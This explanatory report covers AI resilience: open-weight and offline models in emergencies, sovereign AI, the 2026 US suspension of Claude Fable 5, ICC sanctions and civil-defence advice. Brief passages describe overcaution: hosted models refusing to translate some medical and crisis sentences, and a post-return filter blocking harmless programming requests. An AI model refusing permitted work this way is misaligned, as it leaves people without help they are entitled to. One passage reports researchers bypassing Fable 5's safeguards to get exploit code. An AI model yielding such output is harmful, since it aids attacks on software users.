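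These lags keep growing until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

Results on individual tests vary much more. Amazon (2026) published the following scores, most of them from its own runs.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best hosted model |
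|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 86.2 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's private software tasks) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private long tasks) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 |

The open-weight models match the best hosted ones on some public tests but do much worse on private tests, on science and on very long tasks. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally, so private tests are probably a better guide. However, the private tests here belong to Amazon and may favor its own model. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a similar pattern, with open models lagging by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

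The gap is also wide on a coding test published alongside Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 16.7% and the hosted Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6%. But Google's hosted Gemini 4 Argon scored only 16.1%, so users who lost one provider's model and switched to Kimi would sometimes see no drop in performance.

An open-weight model would probably be good enough for a hospital that wants to summarise notes or draft letters during an outage. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data? (2026)* tested models on a similar office task, labelling interviews by topic. The much smaller GPT-OSS-120B gave the best possible label 88.3% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the hosted Claude Sonnet 4.5. An institution that needs AI agents to work unattended for days would lose far more by switching to an open-weight model.

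The main obstacle is hardware. Few town halls own a machine with more than 626 GB of fast memory. K3, an earlier version of Kimi, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need 1,400 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

### What fits on a phone

Models small enough to run on a phone are much further behind. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested open-weight models on about a million questions from real conversations and exams. Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters and fits on some phones, handled 49.6% of them, averaged over four sets of questions. GPT-OSS-120B handled 71.4%. A model handled a conversation question if it did at least as well as a larger open-weight model, so the scores might have been lower in a comparison with the best hosted model.

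Local models could reportedly handle 88.7% of the questions, but this figure assumes that someone always picks the best local model for each one. During an outage, nobody would know which model was best for a given question, and a phone couldn't store them all.

Stored documents can close much of the gap on factual questions. *DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about disasters such as floods, epidemics and chemical accidents. The models answered from memory, then with the right passage mixed in with four distracting ones, and then with only the right passage.

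| Model | From memory | Five passages | Right passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (hosted) | 93.1% | 96.7% | 99.7% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 86.1% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.2% | 93.5% | 96.9% |
| Qwen-3-0.6B | 74.6% | 82.9% | 88.1% |

Answering from memory, Qwen-3-4B made twice as many mistakes as GPT-5.2. With five passages to read, it did better than GPT-5.2 did from memory. This is encouraging, but the right passage was always among the five, and a real search will sometimes miss it. Hosted models have also improved since GPT-5.2.

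The models were worse at writing answers than at choosing them. For open questions, experts listed the key facts a good answer should contain. From memory, Qwen-3-4B included 77% of these facts and GPT-5.2 included 87%. When given the right passage, they included 92% and 95%.

### Trials of first aid, triage and translation

The app that Kang and colleagues built answered 94.5% of 200 multiple-choice first-aid questions correctly, up from 80.5% when the same model worked without the WHO manuals. Optimising the software also cut the wait for the first words of an answer from 14.2 seconds to 3.7. But the questions came from a manual similar to those stored on the phone, and each came with four possible answers, which someone treating a casualty wouldn't have.

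In a test closer to a real emergency, Salvi and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on thousands of first-aid questions and answers, then asked it 41 new questions that it had to answer in its own words. Four large AI models graded the answers from 0 to 5 against Australian and New Zealand guidelines. The best version of the trained model averaged 2.51. None of its ratings was a 5, and 13.4% were 0 or 1, meaning that the answer was wrong or dangerous. A medical professional who graded a sample of the answers gave similar scores.

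One question described a forearm wound still bleeding after ten minutes of firm pressure. The guidelines call for a tourniquet, but a version without retrieval recommended pressing for another 10 to 20 minutes. It also recommended immediate CPR for a conscious adult who was choking, when the guidelines call for back blows and then chest thrusts.

A newer model would probably do better. Salvi and colleagues used one from 2024, and only 5 of the 4,441 answers they trained it on mentioned tourniquets. They also graded strictly, counting abdominal thrusts for choking as dangerous although American guidelines recommend them. Still, half marks on free answers is far below 94.5% on multiple choice, and a frightened parent would be reading the free answers.

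Letting a model retrieve stored documents doesn't always improve its answers. In *Offline-First Quantized AI*, Okenla, John and colleagues (2026) tested a maternal health assistant on 74 questions, with and without stored documents. The documents improved 11 answers, left 52 about the same and made four worse. Another seven got lower ratings for unclear reasons. On a phone with 6 GB of memory, the median answer took 14.3 seconds.

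An offline model may not improve on a printed card for triaging casualties in a disaster. In START, a widely used method, rescuers check whether each person can walk, how they are breathing, whether their circulation is adequate and whether they can follow simple commands. This should take less than a minute per person. Typing a description into a phone and waiting 15 seconds for the reply would slow rescuers down.

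Translation is a better use for an offline model, because a phrasebook lets a doctor ask a refugee where it hurts but doesn't help him understand her reply. But *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic? (2026)* found that models invented content more often, and more seriously, when translating languages with little training data. Hosted GPT models also refused to translate some sentences about medicine and crises, so even a person with a working connection may want a second model.

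### Compared with a book or an offline encyclopedia

Salvi and colleagues made one comparison that resembles a test against a printed guide. They wrote reference answers from the official guidelines and hid them among the model's answers, and every reference answer got a 5. This overstates how well a printed guide would do, because each reference answered exactly the question asked, while someone using a guide has to find the right page first, possibly in the dark with only one hand free.

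Suppose a guide covers 60 of the 100 questions that people ask in a disaster, and is always right about those. A phone model that answers 86 of the 100 correctly, as Qwen-3-4B roughly did from memory, gives 26 more right answers than the guide but also 14 wrong ones. The guide is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 1.9 times (26 / 14) as much harm as a right answer does good. If the model gets 96 right, as it did when given five passages, the threshold rises to 9 (36 / 4).

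Whether to rely on an offline model therefore depends on the question. A wrong answer about a tourniquet can kill, so people should look up life-threatening emergencies in a guide or, better still, learn what to do beforehand. The American Red Cross offers a free app that stores first-aid instructions on the phone. Mistakes about how long cooked rice keeps without a fridge are usually less serious, and few printed guides cover every question of that sort.

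An offline encyclopedia covers far more topics than a guide. With the free program Kiwix, anyone can store the whole of English Wikipedia, including pictures, in roughly 100 GB. The encyclopedia only displays stored articles, so it can't make one up as a model might, but it also can't adapt an explanation to the reader or translate a letter from the water company. It works well with an offline model if the model finds the relevant article and the app displays the original text beside the answer, so that the reader can check the answer against it.

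### Should governments distribute offline models?

The case for distributing offline models is that they cost little and don't depend on the systems most likely to fail. A model that runs on a phone takes up about as much storage as a film, and it keeps working if a provider goes bankrupt, a government orders a cut-off or a ship's anchor breaks an internet cable. Ordinary people already use simple offline AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal.

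The most serious objection to relying on offline models is that they make confident mistakes, which people can't easily check when the web and the telephone are down. *Why Language Models Hallucinate (2025)* describes a test in which an open-weight model was asked for a person's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Asking the same question several times is a useful check that needs no network, because changing answers suggest that the model is guessing. It wouldn't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

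Giving everyone the same offline model could turn a single mistake into a common-cause failure. If ten million phones carry the same bad advice about choking, neighbours who compare answers will all have the same wrong one. Offering two or three unrelated models would reduce this risk but require more testing.

The facts of first aid, arithmetic and grammar change slowly, so an offline model remains useful for them as it ages, and people can replace an outdated manual without replacing the model. But an offline model on a phone can't receive news about which bridge is closed, where there is clean water today or when the power will return, so a battery radio is more useful for these. The model also can't send a payment or book an ambulance. A model on a hospital's server can still read patients' records if the hospital's internal network is working.

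Battery use is a minor concern when running an AI model on a phone, since ten answers use about 1.5% of a full charge. It matters more for a household whose only phone is nearly flat and may be needed for an emergency call.

Offline models seem worth including in emergency preparations as a supplement to printed instructions, provided somebody tests them first, because small changes can make a large difference to how well they perform. When Kang and colleagues replaced only the component that compares meanings, the best model's score rose from 90% to 94.5%. Another model of about the same size, given the same manuals, never scored above 64%. A government would therefore have to test the exact combination of model, documents and software it hands out, and test it again after every update.

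## What national control over AI protects against

Nobody can withdraw a model that is already on a phone, but phones run only small models. Governments that want to protect access to stronger models have turned to sovereign AI, meaning AI whose models, data, computers or operators are, to a stated degree, under a state's control. A state that controls most parts of an AI service can still lose the service through a part it doesn't control.

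### Eight layers of control

Switzerland's Apertus model is a useful example because its developers have published almost everything about it. The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano. Swisscom, a telecom company majority-owned by the Swiss state, offers the model to businesses from data centres in Switzerland.

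| Layer | Who can interrupt the service | What local control changes | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | States that ban exports, makers that withhold spares or updates | Spares buy time, but few countries can make the chips | Foreign |
| Power | Grid operators, neighbouring states, attackers | Less dependence on imports | Mostly Swiss |
| Data centre | Its owner and the state where it stands | No foreign landlord or court can close it | Swiss |
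| Cloud operator | The company that can close accounts | No foreign company can lock users out | Swiss |
| Model weights | Their owner, unless the user holds a copy | The operator can run the model indefinitely | Swiss, and free to download |
| Data | Whoever stores the records the model needs | The records survive the loss of a foreign account | Depends on the customer |
| Staff | Employers, visa offices, armies that call people up | Engineers can restart the service without help from abroad | Mixed |
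| Law | Any state that can punish the operator | Only local authorities can order a stop, in theory | Swiss |

The chips remain the most clearly foreign layer. Nvidia, an American company, designed the ones in Alps and wrote much of the software that runs them. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, using Dutch machines. Switzerland also tends to import electricity in winter, and many researchers at both universities come from abroad.

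Foreign control is most dangerous where it can take effect quickly. A provider can close an account in minutes, but a ban on chip exports would leave the chips already in Lugano running. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips for 54 days, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of about 9% a year. At that rate, a computer with no spares would still have about three-quarters of its chips after three years. A state that fears a sudden cut-off should therefore worry first about who operates the service, which country's law binds the operator and who holds the model's weights.

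Switzerland could have protected itself against the withdrawal of foreign AI by downloading a foreign open-weight model instead of training its own, because the developer could not have taken back the copy. The best of these models are also much stronger than the 2025 version of Apertus, the Swiss model. Training Apertus gave Switzerland people who know how to train models, a model whose training data outsiders can examine, and some insurance in case foreign developers stop releasing their weights.

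The training was cheap by the industry's standards. A common rule of thumb gives the amount of calculation:

Operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which required about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip performed 400 trillion operations a second, training would take 4.4 million chip-hours and cost about $11 million at a rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour. This estimate excludes salaries, failed experiments and the computer, which reportedly cost about 100 million Swiss francs.

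National control also gives the government an off switch, like the one Iran used in its 2026 blackout. Citizens who fear their own government more than a foreign one may be safer with a provider abroad.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The clearest case of a state withdrawing an AI model came in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US export control directive on 12 June ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US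 official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

Americans also lost access to the models because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and turned them off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. That day, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 for its other partners, American and foreign. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

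The government issued the order after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reports that the eight other models it names, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could all produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, but if it is right, the order removed a commercial product while the ability that worried the government remained available in other models.

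The harm was probably small, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few people could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. An order against a model that hospitals had used for two years would do much more harm. When Fable 5 came back, a new filter blocked more harmless programming requests than before.

The next order of this kind could hurt foreigners more. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says that companies now need to consider whether to adopt controls to check users' nationality. If AI providers build such checks, a government could cut off foreigners without inconveniencing its own voters and companies, who had good reason to want Fable 5 back.

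Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Two other reports are less certain. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said the government was choosing which companies and organizations could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that it approves releases. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relays a report that the administration would refuse America's closest allies access to Anthropic's most advanced models. For Fable 5, any such refusal lasted two weeks at most.

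### The International Criminal Court

The case Europeans mention most often is that of Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, whom President Trump sanctioned in February 2025. *Life under sanctions*, an article on the website Justice Info, cites an Associated Press report from that May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, denied that the company had stopped services to the court.

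The two accounts overlap more than the argument about them suggests. Microsoft said in its statement that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services", and that it had never suspended its services to the ICC. So Khan lost his account, but the court kept its other Microsoft services. The statement doesn't make clear whether Microsoft or the court's staff disconnected him, or whether the court would have lost more if he had stayed connected.

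The court then began to prepare for more US sanctions. By September 2026 it had replaced Microsoft's software with openDesk, a German alternative, and made emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). It had also paid staff months in advance. Quell (2026) reports in *‘Piece by piece’* that the United States imposed sanctions on the whole court on 9 October and gave American companies, including technology companies, six months to stop doing business with it.

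A licence that the US Treasury issued the same day partly reverses this. It lets American firms keep supplying and maintaining enterprise software for the court, with no end date, according to Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it was summarising a Dutch newspaper that had questioned the US State Department. The licence might cover an AI assistant built into office software but not direct access to a model.

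James Patrick Sexton, a sanctions researcher interviewed in the Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), thinks the exemptions offer little reassurance, because the US can withdraw them at any time and companies elsewhere will stop serving the court anyway to avoid the risk. ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, had already given up its contracts with the court before the October sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026).

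ProcoliX shows that a local company with local machines and staff can still stop serving a customer if it fears losing its bank or its American suppliers. Apertus shares this weakness in national control. The European Union could use a law called the Blocking Statute to forbid European firms to comply with the sanctions. Sexton doubts that this would work, because a firm that must choose between a European fine and exclusion from the US financial system will usually pay the fine.

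### Withdrawals by companies

Providers also cut off customers on their own initiative. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking developers there who had been using its models through the API. Chinese competitors, including Alibaba and Zhipu, quickly offered to move those developers to their own models. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries such as China, wherever they operate, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore could lose access.

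That same month Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by Israel's defence ministry. *The Guardian* had reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft then found evidence for parts of the story in its own business records. Many people would approve of cutting off these services and object to the treatment of the ICC. In both cases the customer lost access through a decision it did not control, which would concern a defence ministry planning for a long war.

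European sanctions can also lead a provider to suspend services. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft suspended the company's email and other services, although EU sanctions did not bind Nayara in India. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services after about a week.

### What has not happened

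No government has cut an ally off from all of its AI or cloud services, which is what Europeans fear when they talk about an American "kill switch". Lawfare, a website on law and national security, traces that fear partly to the ICC's email dispute. The Fable 5 order cut off every ally, but from only two models, for only 19 days.

A general cut-off of Europe would be very expensive for the United States. The market analysts Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about 70% of Europe's cloud market, and some customers who lost those services would not come back. This makes a deliberate, lasting cut-off unlikely in peacetime. A single court, company or small country is less protected, because an American president could cut it off with little loss to the United States.

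Some people also fear that a foreign state could switch off chips remotely. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its chips, and Nvidia replied that its products have no kill switches. US lawmakers have proposed requiring manufacturers to add a way to verify a chip's location. Location checks could make it easier to enforce a ban on servicing a chip, though they would not stop it from working by themselves.

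### Contracts, open weights, alliances and national capacity

Microsoft's Brad Smith argues that Europeans can keep relying on American providers. In April 2025 he promised that Microsoft would "promptly and vigorously contest" any order to stop its European cloud operations, including in court, according to Fortune. The company also said it would keep a backup of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if necessary. Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025) reports that in November the German software company SAP agreed to keep Microsoft's services running for government customers of its Delos Cloud in an emergency, including one caused by sanctions. Amazon has announced that it will invest €7.8 billion in a separate European cloud with its own staff and management.

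These promises offer some protection, especially where a European company already holds the software and the machines. But a company that promises to contest an order may still obey it. Anthropic complied with the June directive the same day, even though it thought the directive was wrong. A lawsuit over Fable 5 would have had to succeed within 19 days to be of any use. A backup of cloud software also doesn't include the weights of the AI models that customers use through it, which may belong to another company.

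Joshua Tan, of the non-profit Public AI, wants AI to become public infrastructure like roads or water. His organisation gives people access to Apertus and similar models on computers that partners in several countries contribute. A government could do much the same by renting computers from several companies and running open-weight models on them, without building factories or training a model. The order against Fable 5 in June 2026 would not have affected a company that used Kimi on rented European machines. A hosting company can still withdraw its service, as ProcoliX did, but the customer can move the weights to another provider if one has spare chips. Governments could make local providers less likely to withdraw. Sexton suggests that the Netherlands guarantee to protect Dutch companies that keep serving the ICC.

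Francesca Bria, Paul Timmers and Fausto Gernone argue for shared capacity in *EuroStack* (2025), a report for the Bertelsmann Foundation. They propose that Europe build its own supply of everything from chips to cloud services and AI, at a cost of about €300 billion over ten years. The European Commission has a narrower plan, with €20 billion for up to five AI "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. Each site would cost at least €4 billion, far more than most small countries could spend alone.

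Allies can also withdraw cooperation. The EU excluded Switzerland from much of its research programme, Horizon Europe, from 2021 to 2024 after talks on a wider treaty collapsed. A shared data centre would need rules that prevent one member from cutting off another during an unrelated dispute.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a summit in Dubai in 2024 that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence. He has a commercial interest in this advice because Nvidia sells the equipment. Almost no country can produce everything AI requires on its own, and even the United States depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines for its best chips. Countries that pursue national control usually build the upper layers, such as models, at home and import the chips. India, for example, approved a programme of about $1.25 billion in 2024 that pays for computing power and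 Indian models.

The cheapest measures provide most of the protection against a sudden withdrawal of AI services. A state can store several open-weight models, arrange for an operator that no foreign government can easily pressure, and keep enough chips for essential services. Spending a thousand times more would mainly protect it against slower dangers, such as a long chip embargo or the end of open-weight releases. The extra spending might still be worthwhile for reasons other than resilience, such as jobs, military secrecy or bargaining power.

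### Estonia's and Ukraine's copies abroad

Keeping AI computers inside the country protects against a foreign provider withdrawing service, but an enemy can still seize or bomb them, as the March 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf showed.

Estonia, which has 1.3 million people and a border with Russia, has planned for the loss of its territory. The Soviet Union occupied it in 1940, and a wave of cyberattacks hit its government and banks in 2007. In 2017 Estonia signed a treaty with Luxembourg to create a "data embassy", a set of Estonian servers in a Luxembourg government data centre. The servers hold copies of ten essential registers and systems, including those for population, land, companies, pensions and court cases. A government in exile could use these copies to prove, for example, who owned a house in Estonia.

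The treaty matters as much as the servers, because an ordinary customer's machines in Luxembourg are subject to Luxembourg's courts and police. Under the treaty, local officials may not enter the Estonian premises without permission, and nobody may search or seize the equipment. The two countries needed a special agreement because existing embassy law was written for diplomats and their buildings.

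Ukraine had no such arrangement when Russia invaded, and its law had largely kept government data inside the country. Parliament changed the law on 17 February 2022, a week before the invasion. On the day the invasion began, Ukraine's ambassador in London met an Amazon executive, and they listed the data the state most needed to protect. Amazon flew suitcase-sized storage devices to Poland, and they went into Ukraine by road. Officials copied their data onto the devices and sent them back out of the country. By the end of the year Amazon was holding more than 10 petabytes for Ukrainian ministries, universities and companies. Microsoft also moved government data to its data centres elsewhere in Europe, and reported that an early Russian missile attack had struck a Ukrainian government data centre.

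Using devices made sense because 10 petabytes would take 93 days to send over a connection running nonstop at 10 gigabits per second. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, moved some 270 applications and 4 petabytes of data in under 45 days.

Moving its data protected it from missiles but made Ukraine dependent on foreign companies and governments. The companies supported Ukraine, at first largely for free. But Fortune mentions that the Trump administration paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine, which happened in March 2025. The cloud services kept running, but a government that paused intelligence sharing could pause other kinds of help too.

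A state can guard against both invasion and the withdrawal of a foreign host by keeping one copy of its AI system at home and another abroad. Suppose there is a 2% chance over ten years that an invader destroys the home site and a 5% chance that the foreign host withdraws. If these events were independent, the chance of losing both copies would be 0.1%. A host might be more likely to withdraw during an invasion, though, because the invader would threaten it too. If an invasion raised the chance of withdrawal to 50%, the chance of losing both would be 1%. Using two hosts in different alliances would help more than using a larger site with one of them.

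### Moving a running AI service abroad

No state is known to have moved a running national AI service out of an invader's reach. Copying the model would be the easy part of such a move. The 626-gigabyte compressed version of Ergo would transfer in a little over eight minutes on the connection that needed 93 days to transfer Ukraine's data. A government could also store the weights in several countries in advance.

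Chips are much harder to find at short notice. Suppose a million people each ask an assistant ten questions a day, and each answer is 270 tokens long. The service has to generate 31,000 tokens a second on average, and perhaps 94,000 at the busiest time of day. If a server with eight chips can generate 5,000 tokens a second for many users at once, the country needs 19 servers at peak. Renting them all year at $2.50 per chip-hour would cost about $3.3 million.

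A state could rent four of the servers permanently, for about $700,000 a year, and reserve them for hospitals, emergency services and government offices. It could try to rent the other 15 once a war began, but its neighbours might be trying to rent them too. A contract guaranteeing access to those servers would be safer, if the host government could not claim them first.

The backup site abroad also needs current records. An assistant that helps people with their pensions needs the pension register, and if the copy in Luxembourg is a week old, it will give some pensioners wrong answers without warning. Engineers would have to copy changes continuously and rebuild the document indexes with the same embedding model at both sites. The service also needs a sign-in system abroad, because citizens couldn't use the assistant if they could prove their identity only through a server in the occupied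 capital.

Someone must have the authority to order the move abroad, and an invader must not be able to reverse it. If three officials in the capital hold all the passwords, soldiers can capture those officials. To guard against this, the state could require people in two countries to approve any change. On servers at home, disk encryption protects records only after the power is off, because a running server keeps the key in its memory. Staff would therefore need a quick way to shut down the site and destroy its keys, and they would need to practice using it without triggering it by accident.

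Estonia's treaty covers some of the legal problems but was written for stored registers. A treaty for an AI service would also have to settle whether the host's AI rules apply to the service's answers and whether the host may inspect the model's weights. If the chips are American, US export rules might restrict who could use them from abroad. Engineers would need the right to live and work in the host country before a war starts, since men of military age may not be allowed to leave after that.

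Users at home would still need a connection, and a town without one could use only the models on its own machines. Ukraine appears to be heading for a mixture. In late 2025 it chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the basis for a national model. It plans to train the model on Google's computers and later run it on Ukrainian ones. If it also keeps a tested copy abroad, neither a decision by Google nor a Russian missile strike could end the service on its own.

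## How civil defence prepares the public for digital outages

A town that has lost its connection to an AI service cannot use it, even if the service is still running abroad. How the town fares then depends largely on civil defence, the public planning and preparation that keeps a population safe and supplied in war or disaster. Civil defence is much older than AI, and its planners mostly think about water, food, heat, medicine and information, which people also need in a digital outage.

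### Who does what

In Sweden, whoever is responsible for something in normal times stays responsible for it in a crisis. The water company restores the water supply, the municipality goes on caring for frail old people, and the telecom operator repairs its masts. The state commands the armed forces, issues national warnings and coordinates everyone else. Finland follows a similar model, and a state agency there also keeps large reserves of fuel, grain and medicines. Owners of larger buildings have to provide shelters.

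When households can manage alone for the first few days, more help is left for people who cannot. Suppose the taps fail in a town of 40,000 people who each need three litres of drinking water a day. The council has to deliver 120,000 litres a day if nobody has stored any, but only 48,000 a day for the first three days if six in ten people have stored enough to last that long. The Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026) gives the same reason for the British government's campaign. The campaign also promotes the Priority Services Register, which gas, water and electricity companies use to identify customers who may need extra support. Councils, emergency services and utilities plan together in local resilience forums.

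The Swedish rule works badly for AI. A provider in California has no duty to a Swedish town, and no local body was providing the service that residents got from the chatbot, such as answers to questions about rashes and tax forms. When the chatbot fails, nobody is responsible for replacing it unless that responsibility was assigned in advance.

### What governments tell households

In March 2025 the European Union adopted a goal of 72 hours of self-sufficiency, in a strategy partly inspired by German and Nordic pamphlets and apps, according to The Irish Times' *Stockpile 72 hours of supplies in case of disaster or attack* (2025). On 3 November 2026 the European Commission followed it with guidelines for national authorities. These cover household supplies, teaching in schools, disability and how authorities communicate risks, but they are not binding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU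 proposes annual preparedness day to ready citizens for future crises* (2026).

The 72-hour figure is a benchmark rather than a forecast. Commission officials quoted in Newpost's *Κιτ έκτακτης ανάγκης* (2026), a Greek report, expect crises to interrupt power, water, communications and supply chains at once, and think authorities may need time to reach people. They also say a crisis may well last longer than three days. Efthymis Lekkas, who heads Greece's earthquake planning organisation, told Newpost that a failure in an energy or water network can last about three days, though some last much longer.

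Britain launched its "Be Ready" campaign, which also asks people to prepare for three days, on 22 October 2026. The launch announcement mentions storms and wildfires, while the campaign's home page, *Are you emergency ready?*, also mentions cyberattacks. Much of the advice dates from 2024. Sweden's government asks people to prepare for a week in a brochure it sent to every household in late 2024.

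| | Sweden | Finland | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | One week | 72 hours | 72 hours | 3 days |
| Cash | A week's worth, in mixed notes | Some, plus more than one bank card | In the commissioner's 2025 video | Coins and notes |
| Radio | Battery, solar or wind-up | Battery | Shortwave | FM, battery or wind-up |
| Paper | Phone numbers | A guide people can print | Identity papers | Documents, phone numbers, medicine doses |
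| Power | Torch, power bank | Torch, power bank | Other sources of light and heat | Torch, power bank |
| Official information | Public radio, sirens | Public radio, sirens, an app | Left to national authorities | Radio, phone alerts |

The EU column combines the new guidelines with the items that Hadja Lahbib, the commissioner responsible, listed in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The British advice is the most detailed about what to keep on paper. *Be ready for emergencies* tells people to write down radio frequencies, keep printed instructions for any medical equipment they rely on, and list their regular medicines and doses.

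None of these household lists mentions AI assistants, so they contain no advice on what to do if one stops working or on storing an offline model beforehand. This gap is smaller than it seems, because a written list of doses is as useful to someone who would have asked a chatbot as to someone who would have searched the web. But a person who relies on a chatbot to organise her appointments, translate her letters and remember her account details may not realise how much of this she should keep on paper. Adding the line "Write down anything you would normally ask your phone" would help.

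Finland published its national guide online and chose not to mail printed copies, because printing would have cost millions and a website is easier to update. However, a household that hasn't printed the guide may be unable to open it during an outage. According to the European Commission (2026), a panel of EU citizens recommended printed brochures and door-to-door visits to explain the 72-hour advice.

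On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, launched FORTRESS, a programme that will require most American military bases to be able to run for 90 days without outside supplies. *What is FORTRESS?* (Cook, 2026) lists the programme's five parts, which include energy independence and protection against cyberattack, and reports that the cost is unclear and that some of the work could take years. The programme places no requirements on civilians. But many people first heard of it in late October, alongside the British campaign, in articles such as *Pentagon orders bases to plan for 90 days without the grid* (Lin, 2026), and some mistook the military planning standard for a prediction about the whole population.

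### What Americans bought in November 2026

The Microsoft, aviation and bank failures of November 2026 followed within a few weeks and mostly had mundane technical causes. By the evening of Sunday 15 November, Costco had sold out of 21 of the 26 expensive generators on its website, including one priced at about $7,000, according to David Bellinger, a Mizuho Securities analyst quoted in *Britain and the Pentagon told people to get ready in October* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Bellinger blamed anxiety about the email outage, the grounded flights and apocalyptic talk on social media. Costco's finance chief, Gary Millerchip, reported stronger sales of rice, canned goods, water, paper products, generators and batteries.

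But Millerchip dated the increase to the end of October, about two weeks before Microsoft's outage, so the outages cannot have started the buying, though they may have sped it up. The increase coincided with the British campaign, reports about the Pentagon's plan, an urgent US government warning about flaws in software that runs most websites, and a wave of cyberattacks on hundreds of companies, all in late October. It is hard to say which of these influenced shoppers most.

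The sales figures from Survival Frog, an online shop for emergency supplies, have the same problem. *Doomsday prepping goes mainstream* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the shop's sales rose 450% between 27 October and 16 November compared with earlier weeks, and that most of the recent buyers were new customers. Sixteen of those 21 days came before the Microsoft outage. The shop's founder, Byron Walker, attributes the rise to the British, EU and Pentagon announcements, but he profits from the idea that everyone is preparing for disaster. A small shop can also multiply its sales without many more people in the country preparing.

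Costco's official sales figures are less dramatic. Excluding petrol, comparable US sales rose 8.1% in the four weeks to 1 November, the same rate as earlier in the company's financial year. Mizuho estimates that growth reached 11% to 12% in the last week of October and early November. If sales grew by 11.5% in the last of the four weeks, growth in the other three must have averaged about 7%, a little below the usual rate. That is possible, but the surge would then be only a few percentage points, and Lichtenberg notes that some of it may have been holiday shopping. A sold-out page on a website also doesn't show how many generators the shop had to begin with.

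There is no good evidence of a rush for cash. Currency in circulation averaged about $2.5 trillion in the week to 11 November, some 3% more than a year earlier, but that was before the bank outages. Household withdrawals would also be hard to detect in this figure. If each of America's roughly 130 million households had taken out $200, the total would have risen by $26 billion, or about 1%.

### Rumours and official denials

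Wilkins (2026) reports in *The Public Is Prepping for Disaster* that rumours spread in English, French and Russian. One was that the whole United States would go dark for 90 days, which Lotz traces to the Pentagon's plan. According to others, a hidden cyberattack had caused the failures. The affected institutions denied this, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that the failures were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes".

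Clayton's account fits the technical evidence, but other news made it harder to believe. The day after he spoke, the White House removed the national cyber director, and the day after that CNN reported that the FBI was investigating an apparent breach of its national crime database.

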